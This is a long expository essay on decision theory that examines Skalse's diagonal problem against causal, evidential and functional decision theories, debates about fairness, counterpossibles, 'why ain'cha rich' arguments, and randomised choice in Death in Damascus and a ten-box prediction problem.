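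One reply is that two calculations are the same algorithm, in the sense that matters, if the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. This test gives no result when the calculations are so easy that you already know both answers. Its defender argued that it only has to identify copies of the agent itself, and that an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know its own answer. The test is useful for that agent, but it makes "the same algorithm" depend on what the agent knows. An EDT agent that expects to agree with TDT would also count as running the same algorithm as TDT, until it works out what TDT recommends.

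Skalse's proof has a counterpart to the foreign calculator. When T permits only one box, Skalse lets the rival theory invert T's recommendation. An agent who follows the rival theory is also linked to the boxes, but the link works in the agent's favor. If the agent takes the opaque box, T must permit only the transparent one, so the opaque box is full. If the agent takes the transparent box, T must permit only the opaque one, so the opaque box is empty. The agent gets the larger amount either way.

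Near-copies can also help followers of the target theory. In the ten-box problem, Omega puts the million in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. One commenter suggested giving each TDT agent a random bit in its source code, so that agents with one value always take box 1 and agents with the other always take box 2. If Omega simulates an agent that takes box 1, it puts the million in box 2, and agents that take box 2 get it. Agents that take box 1 get the million if Omega simulates one that takes box 2.

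A real agent therefore wins half the time, when its bit differs from the simulated agent's. But Omega said it ran several simulations. If these include equal numbers of both kinds of agent, boxes 1 and 2 are each chosen half the time, so the million goes in box 3 and neither kind wins.

The 2012 post notes that TDT might have many versions, so "an agent running TDT" might be ambiguous. Omega can remove the ambiguity by publishing the source code it simulated. Each version then has its own problem in which other agents do better, although a version Omega didn't simulate may avoid this disadvantage.

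### What the link adds to the proof

In D(T), the preparer names a program, and the proof by cases depends only on that program's verdict. The proof holds regardless of who else counts as running the same procedure or whether acausal influence exists. Followers of Always Transparent leave $2,000 behind even though they don't compare hypothetical scenarios at all. A defender of CDT who thinks acausal influence is an illusion therefore has to accept the same payoffs as everyone else.

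The link explains why no one can get the $2,000 by following T. If T permits only the transparent box, anyone in the room can still take the opaque box and the $2,000 in it, as we saw, but doing so violates T. If T permitted taking the opaque box, the preparer would have left it empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares express a similar point with the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a type and a token. The word "the" is one type, and each appearance of it on this page is a token. Under CDT, an agent considers changing one token, the act it is about to perform. Under FDT, it considers changing the type, which is what the decision function returns wherever something runs it. In D(T), the contents of the boxes change with the type but not with a single token.

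### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

In D(FDT), FDT permits only the transparent box, and this is a mathematical truth about a program. To evaluate the opaque box, a follower of FDT has to suppose that this truth is false. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs a theory of such conditionals and that its defenders admit they lack a satisfactory one.

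If we imagine a follower of FDT taking the opaque box, we have to give up something we know about the problem, and the payoff depends on what we give up.

| What we give up | What the opaque box then contains |
|---|---|
| The agent follows FDT in this choice | $2,000 |
| The preparer worked out FDT's verdict correctly | $2,000 |
| FDT permits only the transparent box | nothing |

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should give up the last of these. They compare CDT's way of imagining a different choice to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz replies that CDT requires nothing impossible. When we ask what would happen if someone took only one box in Newcomb's problem, we imagine that their decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor, who is fallible, got it wrong, as in the middle row of the table.

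Schwarz also thinks that FDT's claims about what would happen conflict with ordinary English. If an agent faces an empty box that nothing they do can affect, the natural answer to "What would you get if you took it?" is "An empty box". By the same standard, a follower of FDT in D(FDT) would get $2,000 by taking the opaque box. He advises defenders of FDT to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to say instead that they evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares can largely accept this, since they describe their hypotheticals as tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper, not as beliefs about the world.

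Schwarz's main objection is that nobody knows how to work out what follows from the supposition. Mathematicians suppose false things when they prove a result by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's supposition worked like that, supposing that FDT permitted taking the opaque box would imply both that the box is empty and that it contains $2,000. The misleading payoff in the five-and-ten problem arose in much the same way, from a conditional with a false first half.

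Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is a good comparison for an agent that hasn't yet worked out FDT's verdict, because that agent is also uncertain about a piece of mathematics. The comparison is weaker once the agent knows the verdict and that uncertainty is gone, which is the situation in which FDT was supposed to be more stable than EDT.

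The formal proposal for FDT avoids deriving anything from a false statement. The agent starts with a diagram of what depends on what, sets F to "opaque", and recalculates only what depends on F. In D(FDT), F has one arrow to the agent's choice and another to the preparer's finding, which determines the contents. Changing F therefore empties the box in the recalculation without producing a contradiction.

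Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know how to construct such a diagram in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In a diagonal problem, however, the program's text shows where the preparer runs the theory, so there is little doubt about where the arrows go.

Schwarz has two further worries that the diagram doesn't remove. One is that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, because the arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. A simple diagram hides this problem by treating F as a single unexplained variable. If we add the steps FDT takes to reach its verdict, they still lead to "transparent" while F is set to "opaque".

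The other worry is that if FDT returned "opaque" in D(FDT), it might also return different answers in other problems. FDT might then recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing differently in those problems.

The supposition also covers other people who follow FDT. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children who knows that having them would make life miserable. This person values existing, even miserably, and has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance this person would never have been born. So FDT recommends having them, and the person is miserable, while a follower of CDT would have no children and a better life.

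A commenter objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because his existence didn't depend on it the way the child's does. Schwarz replied that the child only needs some reason to believe it was the same.

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be about FDT. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option in this problem". That supposition might easily have been true, so it involves no false mathematics, and it doesn't change what the father did. In Newcomb's problem it leads to the same choice as FDT, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces. Schwarz notes that an agent of the supposed kind might not follow FDT, but doesn't see why that would matter.

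Schwarz's supposition, "if I were the kind of agent who takes this box", matters in D(FDT) because the preparer there responds to FDT and not to the agent. If I were the kind of agent who takes the opaque box, FDT would still permit only the transparent one, and I would get $2,000. A theory that used this supposition would therefore take the opaque box in D(FDT) and get the money. But in the diagonal problem built against that theory, it would do no better than CDT does in D(CDT). If the theory permitted only the transparent box, the opaque box would be full, and being the kind of agent who takes the opaque box would look better. If it permitted the opaque box, that box would be empty, and being the kind of agent who takes the transparent one would look better.

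## Whether the problem is a fair test and both agents face the same one

In D(T), followers of T earn less than followers of some rival theory, and anyone who accepts the set-up has to accept those amounts. A defender of T can still deny that this counts against T, by arguing that the problem may be rigged or that the two agents may not face the same choice.

Some problems are clearly rigged. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT in the past choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats much better, but this is no evidence that CDT is right. A predictor could similarly rig a box problem against CDT by scanning each visitor's brain and leaving the opaque box empty if the visitor follows CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reject CDT, but they agree that such a predictor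 would treat CDT's followers unfairly.

To dismiss D(T) on the same grounds, we need a principle that excludes both it and the dinner. As Skalse remarks, it isn't obvious what that principle would be.

### Definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. An offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, because the payoff doesn't depend on why an agent chooses X. It would be unfair to pay the $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet, and not to those who choose it because they want money.

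While developing timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky gave a more careful definition. He pointed out that a record of people's choices and outcomes can mislead us. Suppose nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week, and the few who take vaccine B are ill for a month. Suppose also that people with a second genotype would recover from B in a day, but by coincidence none of them has taken it. The record then makes the outcome seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, but carriers of the second genotype who know how they would respond should take B.

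Yudkowsky therefore looked at the mechanism that produces the payoffs. In a "decision-determined" problem, this mechanism depends only on the sort of choice the agent makes in that problem, and on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem qualifies in its usual form, since the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version doesn't qualify because, in a footnote, he had the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin, so the payoff also depends on how the agent chooses.

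Yudkowsky also described a narrower class, "action-determined" problems, in which the mechanism may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem is not in this class, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. He thought CDT does as well as any theory in these problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. The second condition excludes a problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anybody who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payout depends on behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting, but they hope that one theory might match or beat all its rivals in fair problems, if somebody can make fairness precise.

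D(T) appears fair by these definitions. As Skalse points out, the preparer doesn't need to know which theory the visitor follows, and the outcome depends only on which box the visitor takes. If T's verdict depends on beliefs, the rule also includes a prior, but that prior is the same for every visitor. D(T) is even action-determined, unlike Newcomb's problem. So a causal theorist who objects that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for their predispositions can't make that complaint about D(T).

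As we saw, a follower of CDT can't have accurate beliefs about the opaque box in D(CDT), so a strict reader might call that problem unfair under the condition about accurate beliefs. That objection doesn't apply to D(FDT), because a follower of FDT can know what is in the boxes and still take the $1,000. Oddly, then, the condition excuses CDT but not FDT, the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

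Yudkowsky's argument about an imagined agent called Gloria seems to rule out results like this, but it doesn't cover a diagonal problem built against Gloria's own rule. Gloria knows the payoff of each sort of choice in any decision-determined problem and always makes the choice with the highest payoff. Nobody can beat her in such a problem, since everyone faces the same payoffs. But in the diagonal problem, she would have to take whichever box has more money in it, and we saw that this rule gives no definite verdict there. So she can't know the amounts, as the argument requires her to.

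### Stricter rules and what else they exclude

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem much like D(FDT). They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. They find the game intuitively unfair to her and suggest comparing her result with how Carl, who follows CDT, does in the matching game, where players are punished for acting as a copy of Carl does. But they don't know how to find the matching game for an unfair problem in general, or whether one always exists.

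A diagonal problem is easy to adapt to each theory, because we only have to change the name of the target. If we judge each theory by its own diagonal problem, EDT and FDT get $1,000 each, assuming the follower of EDT hasn't yet worked out EDT's verdict. Always Opaque gets nothing. No theory can guarantee its followers more than $1,000, so none is better than a theory that reliably gets $1,000. The same method makes TDT look good in the two-box problem from 2012, since followers of CDT get far less in the version that names CDT.

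This may be a sensible way to compare theories, but it no longer compares people who have the same options. In EDT's own diagonal problem, EDT's followers have a full opaque box and Always Opaque's followers have an empty one. We objected to Schwarz's dinner for the same reason, because the guests had different menus.

A blunter rule would exclude every problem whose description mentions a particular decision theory. This would exclude D(T), but also a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent known to follow CDT, which any theory ought to handle. The preparer could also evade the rule by writing out the steps of T without naming it. To prevent that, we would have to exclude every program that gives the same verdicts as T, and it follows from Turing's work that no program can recognise them all.

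We could instead exclude any problem in which the payoffs depend on somebody's forecast or calculation of a choice in that same problem. This would rule out Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, which some causal theorists might welcome, but it would also rule out a much more ordinary case described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A person stranded in the desert asks a passing driver for a lift and promises to pay at home. The driver is a good judge of character and will help only if the person seems likely to pay. The driver isn't rigging the problem against any theory, and it would be strange if a theory of rational choice didn't apply to the stranded person's decision.

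One LessWrong contributor looked for a definition of fairness that would also cover games between programs. It had to exclude a program that tries to cooperate only with blue-eyed partners, and a second program that tries to cooperate only with partners who predictably cooperate with the first, since eye colour would still matter indirectly. The contributor proposed that the other players may respond only to what they expect agents to do in fair settings, and that any further agents they consider must themselves be fair. This definition refers to itself. The contributor considered stopping the regress by requiring each further agent to be simpler than the one thinking about it, but worried that this would exclude too much. That requirement would probably exclude D(T), where the preparer consults T while T may be reasoning about the preparer.

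### An ultimatum game against an agent of the same kind

Another contributor to the forum argued that every agent is irrational in some problem, using a game that looks less contrived than D(T). Two players each name a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. If the total is $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose your opponent follows a logical decision theory (LDT). If you follow one too, you can't expect more than $5, because the game is symmetrical and never pays out more than $10 in total. Now suppose a rock with "$9" painted on it takes your place. The opponent sees that the rock will "name" $9 whatever happens, so the opponent names $1 and the rock gets $9. If we judge agents by their winnings, the rock is more rational than you. The contributor thought a follower of CDT would get only $1 in your place, because the opponent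 would name $9 and expect the follower to accept $1.

The argument extends to any agent X. If X always gives in to the rock by naming $1, then X averages at most $5 against a copy of itself, while the rock would get $9 in X's place. If X doesn't always give in, it sometimes gets nothing against the rock, and an agent that always names $1 would do better.

A critic replied that this game isn't fair because the opponent gives in to a rock but not to a person who names $9, so the payoff depends on the player's algorithm. The critic compared it to a game that pays $100 to everybody who has never followed LDT. The contributor answered that if a game against a follower of LDT is unfair, LDT isn't a fair sort of agent. The contributor added that it would be odd to praise LDT as the best theory for fair problems if meeting one of its own followers isn't a fair problem.

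The contributor and the critic meant different things by "fair". The contributor considers a game fair if it is reasonable to expect a theory's followers to play it, and they can certainly expect to meet each other. The critic considers a game fair if everyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff. By the contributor's own account, the game fails the critic's test. If you build a robot that always names $9 because you have noticed how well rocks do, the opponent will refuse to give in to it. The robot then gets nothing, while a rock that also names $9 gets $9.

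D(T) passes the critic's test. The payoff is the same whether a rock rolls onto the opaque box, a robot built to take the box does so, or a philosopher takes it after long thought. So the critic's objection to the ultimatum game doesn't apply to D(T), even though the ultimatum game seems more natural.

### Three ways of being in the same situation

Even if the problem is fair, a follower of T and a follower of the rival theory may face it in different situations. Skalse distinguishes three ways two situations can be the same.

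Two agents' problems are *physically* equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, the same actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities. They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they decide. They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

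In D(T), both agents enter the same room and read the same rules. But if each agent knows which theory they follow and hasn't yet worked out T's verdict, the two disagree about what taking the opaque box would reveal. If agents must be epistemically equivalent to face the same problem, these two face different problems, and we can't judge T by the rival's extra $1,000.

Skalse thinks this reply may be satisfactory but points out that it also applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT both know which theory they follow. Each can predict their own choice and infer what the predictor has done, so the EDT follower is confident that the million is there and the CDT follower is confident that it isn't. They too would be facing different problems. A supporter of EDT who uses this reply to dismiss D(EDT) could then no longer argue against CDT by pointing out that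 such one-boxers end up richer.

| | D(T): follower of T and follower of a rival | Newcomb's problem: followers of EDT and CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Do they find the same amounts in the boxes? | always | rarely, if the predictor is good |
| Do they observe the same things before choosing? | yes | yes |
| Do they have the same probabilities? | not if they know their own theories | not if they can predict their own choices |

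Taken literally, the requirement rules out any comparison between theories whose followers know which theory they follow. If you know that you follow EDT and I know that I follow CDT, we assign different probabilities to the proposition "I follow EDT", even when we are only deciding whether to take an umbrella. A more reasonable requirement is that the agents agree on how likely each state is given each option. They can agree on this in the umbrella case because neither person's theory has any bearing on the weather.

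This weaker requirement isn't neutral. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica holds that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She calculates the average return of each option from the probability of each state given that option. Anyone who faces the same choice as Erica will therefore get the same figures, and since she takes the option with the highest figure, she can expect to do at least as well as they do in the long run. By Erica's standard, nobody who faces the same choice as a follower of EDT can expect to do better, in D(EDT) or any other problem.

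The reply also depends on the agents' knowing their own theories. Suppose two people are each 60 per cent confident that they follow EDT and 40 per cent confident that they follow a theory that gives the opposite verdicts. In fact, one follows EDT and the other follows the opposite theory. Neither has worked out which box EDT permits, and each considers the two boxes equally likely. As before, the preparer builds these beliefs into the problem.

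If one of these people takes the opaque box, either they follow EDT, in which case EDT permits the box and it is empty, or they follow the other theory, in which case EDT forbids the box and it contains $2,000. The second possibility has a probability of 40 per cent, so taking the box is worth $800. EDT therefore recommends the transparent box, and the preparer puts $2,000 in the opaque one. The follower of EDT gets $1,000, and the other person, with exactly the same beliefs, gets $2,000. If both had been 60 per cent sure of following the other theory, the opaque box would have looked worth $1,200, so EDT would have recommended it and it would have been empty.

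So even if we insist on epistemic equivalence, a rival does better in some diagonal problems. A defender of EDT could reply that people who don't know which theory they follow are unusual, but they are no more unusual than the preparer, and many people who choose sensibly have never heard of EDT.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they're so smart. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He argued that they aren't rich because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people.

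The philosopher James Joyce has a two-boxer called Rachel give this answer. Her friend Irene, who took one box, asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, because the predictor would then have given her the million. But she is wishing for Irene's options rather than her choice. Even if Rachel had been the one-boxing type, she would have done better to take both boxes.

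Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this answer with a variant called Bluecomb. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month, and usually gets $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both boxes, and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer only because of eye colour, and loses out on $1,000 each time by not taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, with some property of the brain in place of blue eyes.

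In cases named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone acts of their own accord, but a hidden device would have forced them to do the same thing if they hadn't. Supporters of these cases claim that the device leaves the person no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also use the defence that two-boxers had no opportunity to make more than $1,000.

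Wells allows that wealth can indicate good choices. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, but can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. On average, someone who takes it for free gains $1,000 and someone who pays loses $2,000. Both have had the same opportunities, so the best explanation of the difference is that one chooses well and the other badly.

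D(T) gives everyone the same opportunities too. It is stricter than the coin toss, where two people have equal chances but may find different things in the box. So a follower of T who ends up poor can't say, as Rachel does, that the money was never there. As Skalse notes, the causal theorist's best-known defence in Newcomb's problem is therefore not available in D(CDT).

D(T) still differs from the coin toss, because its preparer chose T as the target, while nobody chose the coin with either person's theory in mind. This targeting is another possible explanation, besides bad advice, of why T's followers are poorer. It isn't a complete explanation, because the preparer can only make the money depend on T's advice, and that advice still leads T's followers to the smaller amount. But the rival theory has a diagonal problem of its own, so its followers' better result in D(T) doesn't show that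 it gives better advice in general.

Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, proposes another way to equalise opportunities. She considers the long run of cases a person would face if they kept making the same choice, and asks whether the alternative would have earned more in those same cases. By this test, one-boxing is irrational, because someone who always takes one box would have made $1,000 more each time by taking both.

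T fails the test in D(T) whichever single box it permits, because the other box always contains more. Erica raises the same difficulty with a game about two doors. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, and opening the white door in those same cases would have averaged $80. The same is true with the doors swapped, so the test counts either choice as irrational. Chloe is unwilling to accept that there is no rational choice, and gives up the test in this form.

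Erica's own test compares how each option does in its own long run. By this test, T is right to permit only the transparent box in D(T), whatever the rival earns, because T's followers then get $1,000 instead of nothing.

Comparisons of wealth can also count against EDT. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a case that Frank Arntzenius devised, in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. Followers of EDT always back the Red Sox, because if they are going to win, they would rather win $2 than $1, and if they are going to lose, they would rather lose $1 than $2. They can expect to win one bet and lose nine, for a net loss of $7. Followers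 of CDT ignore the predictor, back the Yankees, and can expect a net gain of $7.

Wells adds to the same coin toss a predictor who switches a light on or off according to what is in the box and whether the agent will pay for it. A follower of EDT who saw the light would pay $3,000 for the box whether the light was on or off. Knowing this, they pay $2,000 to avoid looking, take the box for nothing and lose $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* replies on behalf of EDT that Wells has not described a problem in which EDT's followers end up poorer with the same opportunities. This dispute doesn't affect D(EDT), because the agent there makes only one choice and the preparer need not predict what this particular agent will do.

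Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, the first does better on average than the second in some cases, and concludes that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't show much. *Richness and rationality* similarly argues that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. If this is right, premise 4 of the diagonal argument needs care, because a single loss may show that a theory can be beaten, which is all Skalse set out to prove, without showing that anyone should stop following it.

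### Whether T is right to take the $1,000

A defender of T could accept that the problem is fair and that everyone in it faces the same choice, and still say that T gives the right advice. The person who makes the most money isn't always the one who chose best. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually irrational even if the ticket wins.

Skalse notes that the lottery comparison is imperfect, because the buyer doesn't know which ticket will win, while an agent in D(T) has information that logically determines what is in both boxes. A better defence of T, if it permits only the transparent box, is that no other verdict would have got its followers more. This defence doesn't apply to Always Opaque, whose followers get nothing.

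But a follower of the rival theory takes the opaque box and leaves with $2,000, and we would hardly want to call that a mistake. So it is rational for one person to take the transparent box and for another to take the opaque one, although they have the same options, the same evidence about the boxes and the same desire for money, and differ only in which theory they follow. Skalse finds it unclear how to spell out a view on which this difference affects what is rational, and suspects that such a view would amount to saying that the two people face different problems.

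We can separate two questions. The first is which box a person in the room should take. The answer is the opaque one, and a friend who had looked inside would give this advice to everybody, including followers of T. The second is which verdict T should return. The answer is the transparent box, because any other verdict would have led the preparer to leave the opaque box empty. Both answers are correct, and they don't conflict. But decision theories are supposed to answer the first question. Telling someone that what to do in D(T) depends on which theory they already follow doesn't tell them which theory to follow.

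The two-boxers' reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality has a similar weakness. Meacham points out that any theory will judge the acts it recommends to be rational, so the reply shows only that CDT is consistent and gives no reason to agree to anyone who doesn't already accept CDT.

Meacham also discusses when a decision rule recommends itself, meaning that it ranks acting as its followers do among the best ways to act. T does badly by this standard when its followers expect to face D(T). Suppose T permits only one box, and before entering the room a follower can commit to doing the opposite of whatever T permits there. The contents depend only on T's verdict in the room, so the commitment doesn't change them, and it is worth exactly $1,000 whichever box T permits. EDT, CDT and FDT would all recommend making this commitment. So if D(FDT) is fair, it is an exception to Yudkowsky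 and Soares's claim that, as far as they know, followers of FDT never have reason to switch theories in fair problems.

A defender might answer that T's followers do badly only because they usually can't commit themselves in advance, and that the theory is not to blame for this. Meacham considers this excuse for other theories and rejects it. A problem in which agents can bind themselves is a different problem, and doing well there doesn't make up for doing badly in the original one. The excuse is even weaker in D(T), because agents don't need any special power of commitment to take the better box.

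## Whether choosing at random escapes the argument

A preparer who has worked out which box a theory permits can make it the wrong box. Someone following the theory might avoid this by choosing at random, so that there is no definite choice to work out. This helps if the preparer has to know which box the follower will take, but it may not help if the preparer only has to know how likely the follower is to take each one.

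### The guessing contest

Suppose a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects you not to take. You get nothing if you decide by any fixed method that the predictor can run, but if you toss a fair coin that it can't foresee, you have an even chance of getting the money, whichever box it is in.

You can't do better than tossing a coin if the predictor knows how you choose. Let *p* be the probability that you take the left box. If *p* is above one half, the money is in the right box and you win with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is below one half, the money is in the left box and you win with probability *p*. Either way, you win less than half the time. The same limit applies to anyone facing a predictor that knows how they choose, so no theory does better here than one whose followers toss a coin.

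A commenter in the 2012 thread described this contest, with the predictor simulating the player. Another replied that it shows why decision theories must allow random choices, and that people face such contests all the time, for example when someone tries to guess the combination of a safe or posts guards on an escape route.

### Death in Damascus and the merchant's coin

Death in Damascus is a similar contest with a life at stake. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought it into decision theory in 1978. In their version, a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and the next day finds Death there to keep their appointment. An older version appears in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, according to *Death in Damascus*, an online note on the case.

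Choosing at random helps the man only if Death can't predict the result either. In a version from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If he starts out 90 per cent sure that he will stay, then under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. This makes him more inclined to flee, which makes Aleppo look more dangerous. He settles at a 50.05 per cent probability of staying, where the two options look equally good. If he then decides with a mental coin that has that bias, Death can predict the result even though he can't, so he dies in whichever city he chooses.

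In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that even Death can't predict. Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is *d*. Choosing either city without the coin means almost certain death, while using the coin gives an even chance of survival and has an expected value of 5 − *d*. A follower of EDT therefore pays the merchant.

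CDT never recommends paying for the coin. If the man thinks Death is in Damascus with probability *e*, going to Aleppo is worth 10*e* and staying is worth 10(1 − *e*). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which beats the coin's 5 − *d* after the fee. In general, under CDT a random choice is worth the average of the options it chooses between, so a coin is never worth more than the best of them, and any fee makes it worth less.

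Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT against Ahmed. Lu replies that the man could toss the penny he was going to pay with. Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99 per cent of penalties. One watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment. The other decides where to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. Lu would use it against the first goalkeeper but not the second, who has already decided. Lu thinks Death is like the second goalkeeper, because he filled in his appointment book in advance.

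A follower of CDT who ends up undecided between the cities must still go to one of them. Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death* that the result depends on whether Death can predict which one.

| What Death can foresee | Average for a follower of CDT who stays undecided | Average for a follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the outcome of indecision | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
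| only the outcome of indecision | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case, in the third row, is the only one in which EDT does better. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided there, because an undecided person can be certain of dying, and any definite choice looks better than that. But no definite choice is stable either. Someone who is sure of going to one city prefers the other, and someone who is sure of tossing the coin would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. CDT may therefore permit no option in this case.

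Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the fee is the loss of both arms, and EDT still recommends paying it. Someone who expects to pay believes that Death's location doesn't depend on the coin, so going straight to Aleppo would give them the same chance of survival and let them keep both arms.

Death makes a separate forecast for each person, so a follower of CDT who dies can say, as two-boxers do, that the person who tossed the coin had better prospects from the start. As we saw, a follower of CDT can't give this reply in a diagonal problem.

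### Ten boxes and a rule for ties

The guessing contest becomes a diagonal problem if the predictor studies a follower of T, no matter who is about to choose. If T recommends tossing a fair coin, the predictor has no reason to prefer either box. If the predictor then tosses its own coin to decide where to put the $100, everybody wins half the time. But if it always puts the money in the left box when it can't decide, anyone who knows this can take the left box and be sure of the $100, while followers of T still win only half the time.

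The ten-box problem from 2012 uses this trick. Each agent takes one box, and Omega has put $1 million in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take. If boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

The argument works for any theory T and any number of boxes *n*. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities with which a follower of T takes each box. They add up to 1, so they can't all be greater than 1/*n*, and the smallest is at most 1/*n*. The money is in a box with the smallest probability, so

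P(the follower wins) = min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ 1/*n*.

The two sides are equal only if the follower takes every box with the same probability. With ten boxes, T therefore does best by recommending a uniform random choice, which wins 10 per cent of the time. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and a rival who works this out can take box 1 and win for certain. If T recommends unequal probabilities, the rival can take the box that the follower is least likely to take. With a thousand boxes, the follower's best chance falls to 0.1 per cent, while the rival can still win every time.

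The tie-breaking rule defeats randomisation. If Omega picked at random from the tied boxes, everyone would win 10 per cent of the time, so a uniform choice would do as well as any other. Skalse's D(T) also has a fixed rule for such cases, which leaves the opaque box empty whenever T permits both boxes.

Omega needs to know the exact probabilities, and simulations may not reveal them. Suppose each simulated follower chooses uniformly at random, and Omega only counts how often each box is chosen. After one simulation, nine boxes tie at zero, so the money is in box 1 unless the simulated follower took box 1. A rival who takes box 1 therefore wins 90 per cent of the time. After many simulations, ties for last place are rare and which box comes last is random, so the same rival wins little more than 10 per cent of the time. To keep the rival's advantage, Omega has to work out the probabilities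 from the follower's program.

A follow-up to the 2012 post by the same author, *sneaky strategies for tdt*, suggests a way to exploit this need for precision. Followers could make one box very slightly less likely than the rest and choose which box by a long calculation that Omega can do but their rivals can't. Omega puts the money in that box, but the rivals have to guess which one it is, so they win only about 10 per cent of the time. The followers win slightly less than 10 per cent of the time, so they gain nothing, but their rivals lose nearly all of their advantage.

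### What an agent expects of itself

Theorem 1 of *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, which we met as a result about Emma, Dan and *n* opaque boxes, gives a similar bound on a different quantity. Emma and Dan are two parts of one agent, Alice. Emma forms beliefs and Dan makes choices. Emma judges choices by conditional expectation, so a choice X is *counterfactually bad* if some alternative Y has

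E(R | Y) > E(R | X),

where R is the reward. For these expectations to be defined, Emma must give every choice a probability above zero. The paper calls this "imperfect knowledge".

The predictor puts the reward in the lowest-numbered box that Emma thinks Dan has a probability of at most 1/*n* of taking. She can work out which box this is, and by her own standard, taking any other box is bad. She must therefore give a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to Dan choosing badly.

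This theorem limits only how often Emma *expects* Dan to win, whereas the ten-box problem limits how often a follower actually wins. Suppose Emma thinks Dan has a 10 per cent chance of taking each of ten boxes but, unknown to her, he always takes box 1. The reward is in box 1, so he always gets it. A follower of T can't win this way, because Omega uses the probabilities with which followers actually choose. If Dan instead rolls a fair ten-sided die to choose and Emma knows this, he wins exactly 10 per cent of the time, as she expects.

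Alice can't make her beliefs and choices match by having Emma tell Dan where the reward is. If Emma expects Dan to listen, she becomes nearly certain that he will take the box she names, and under the predictor's rule the reward then goes in another box.

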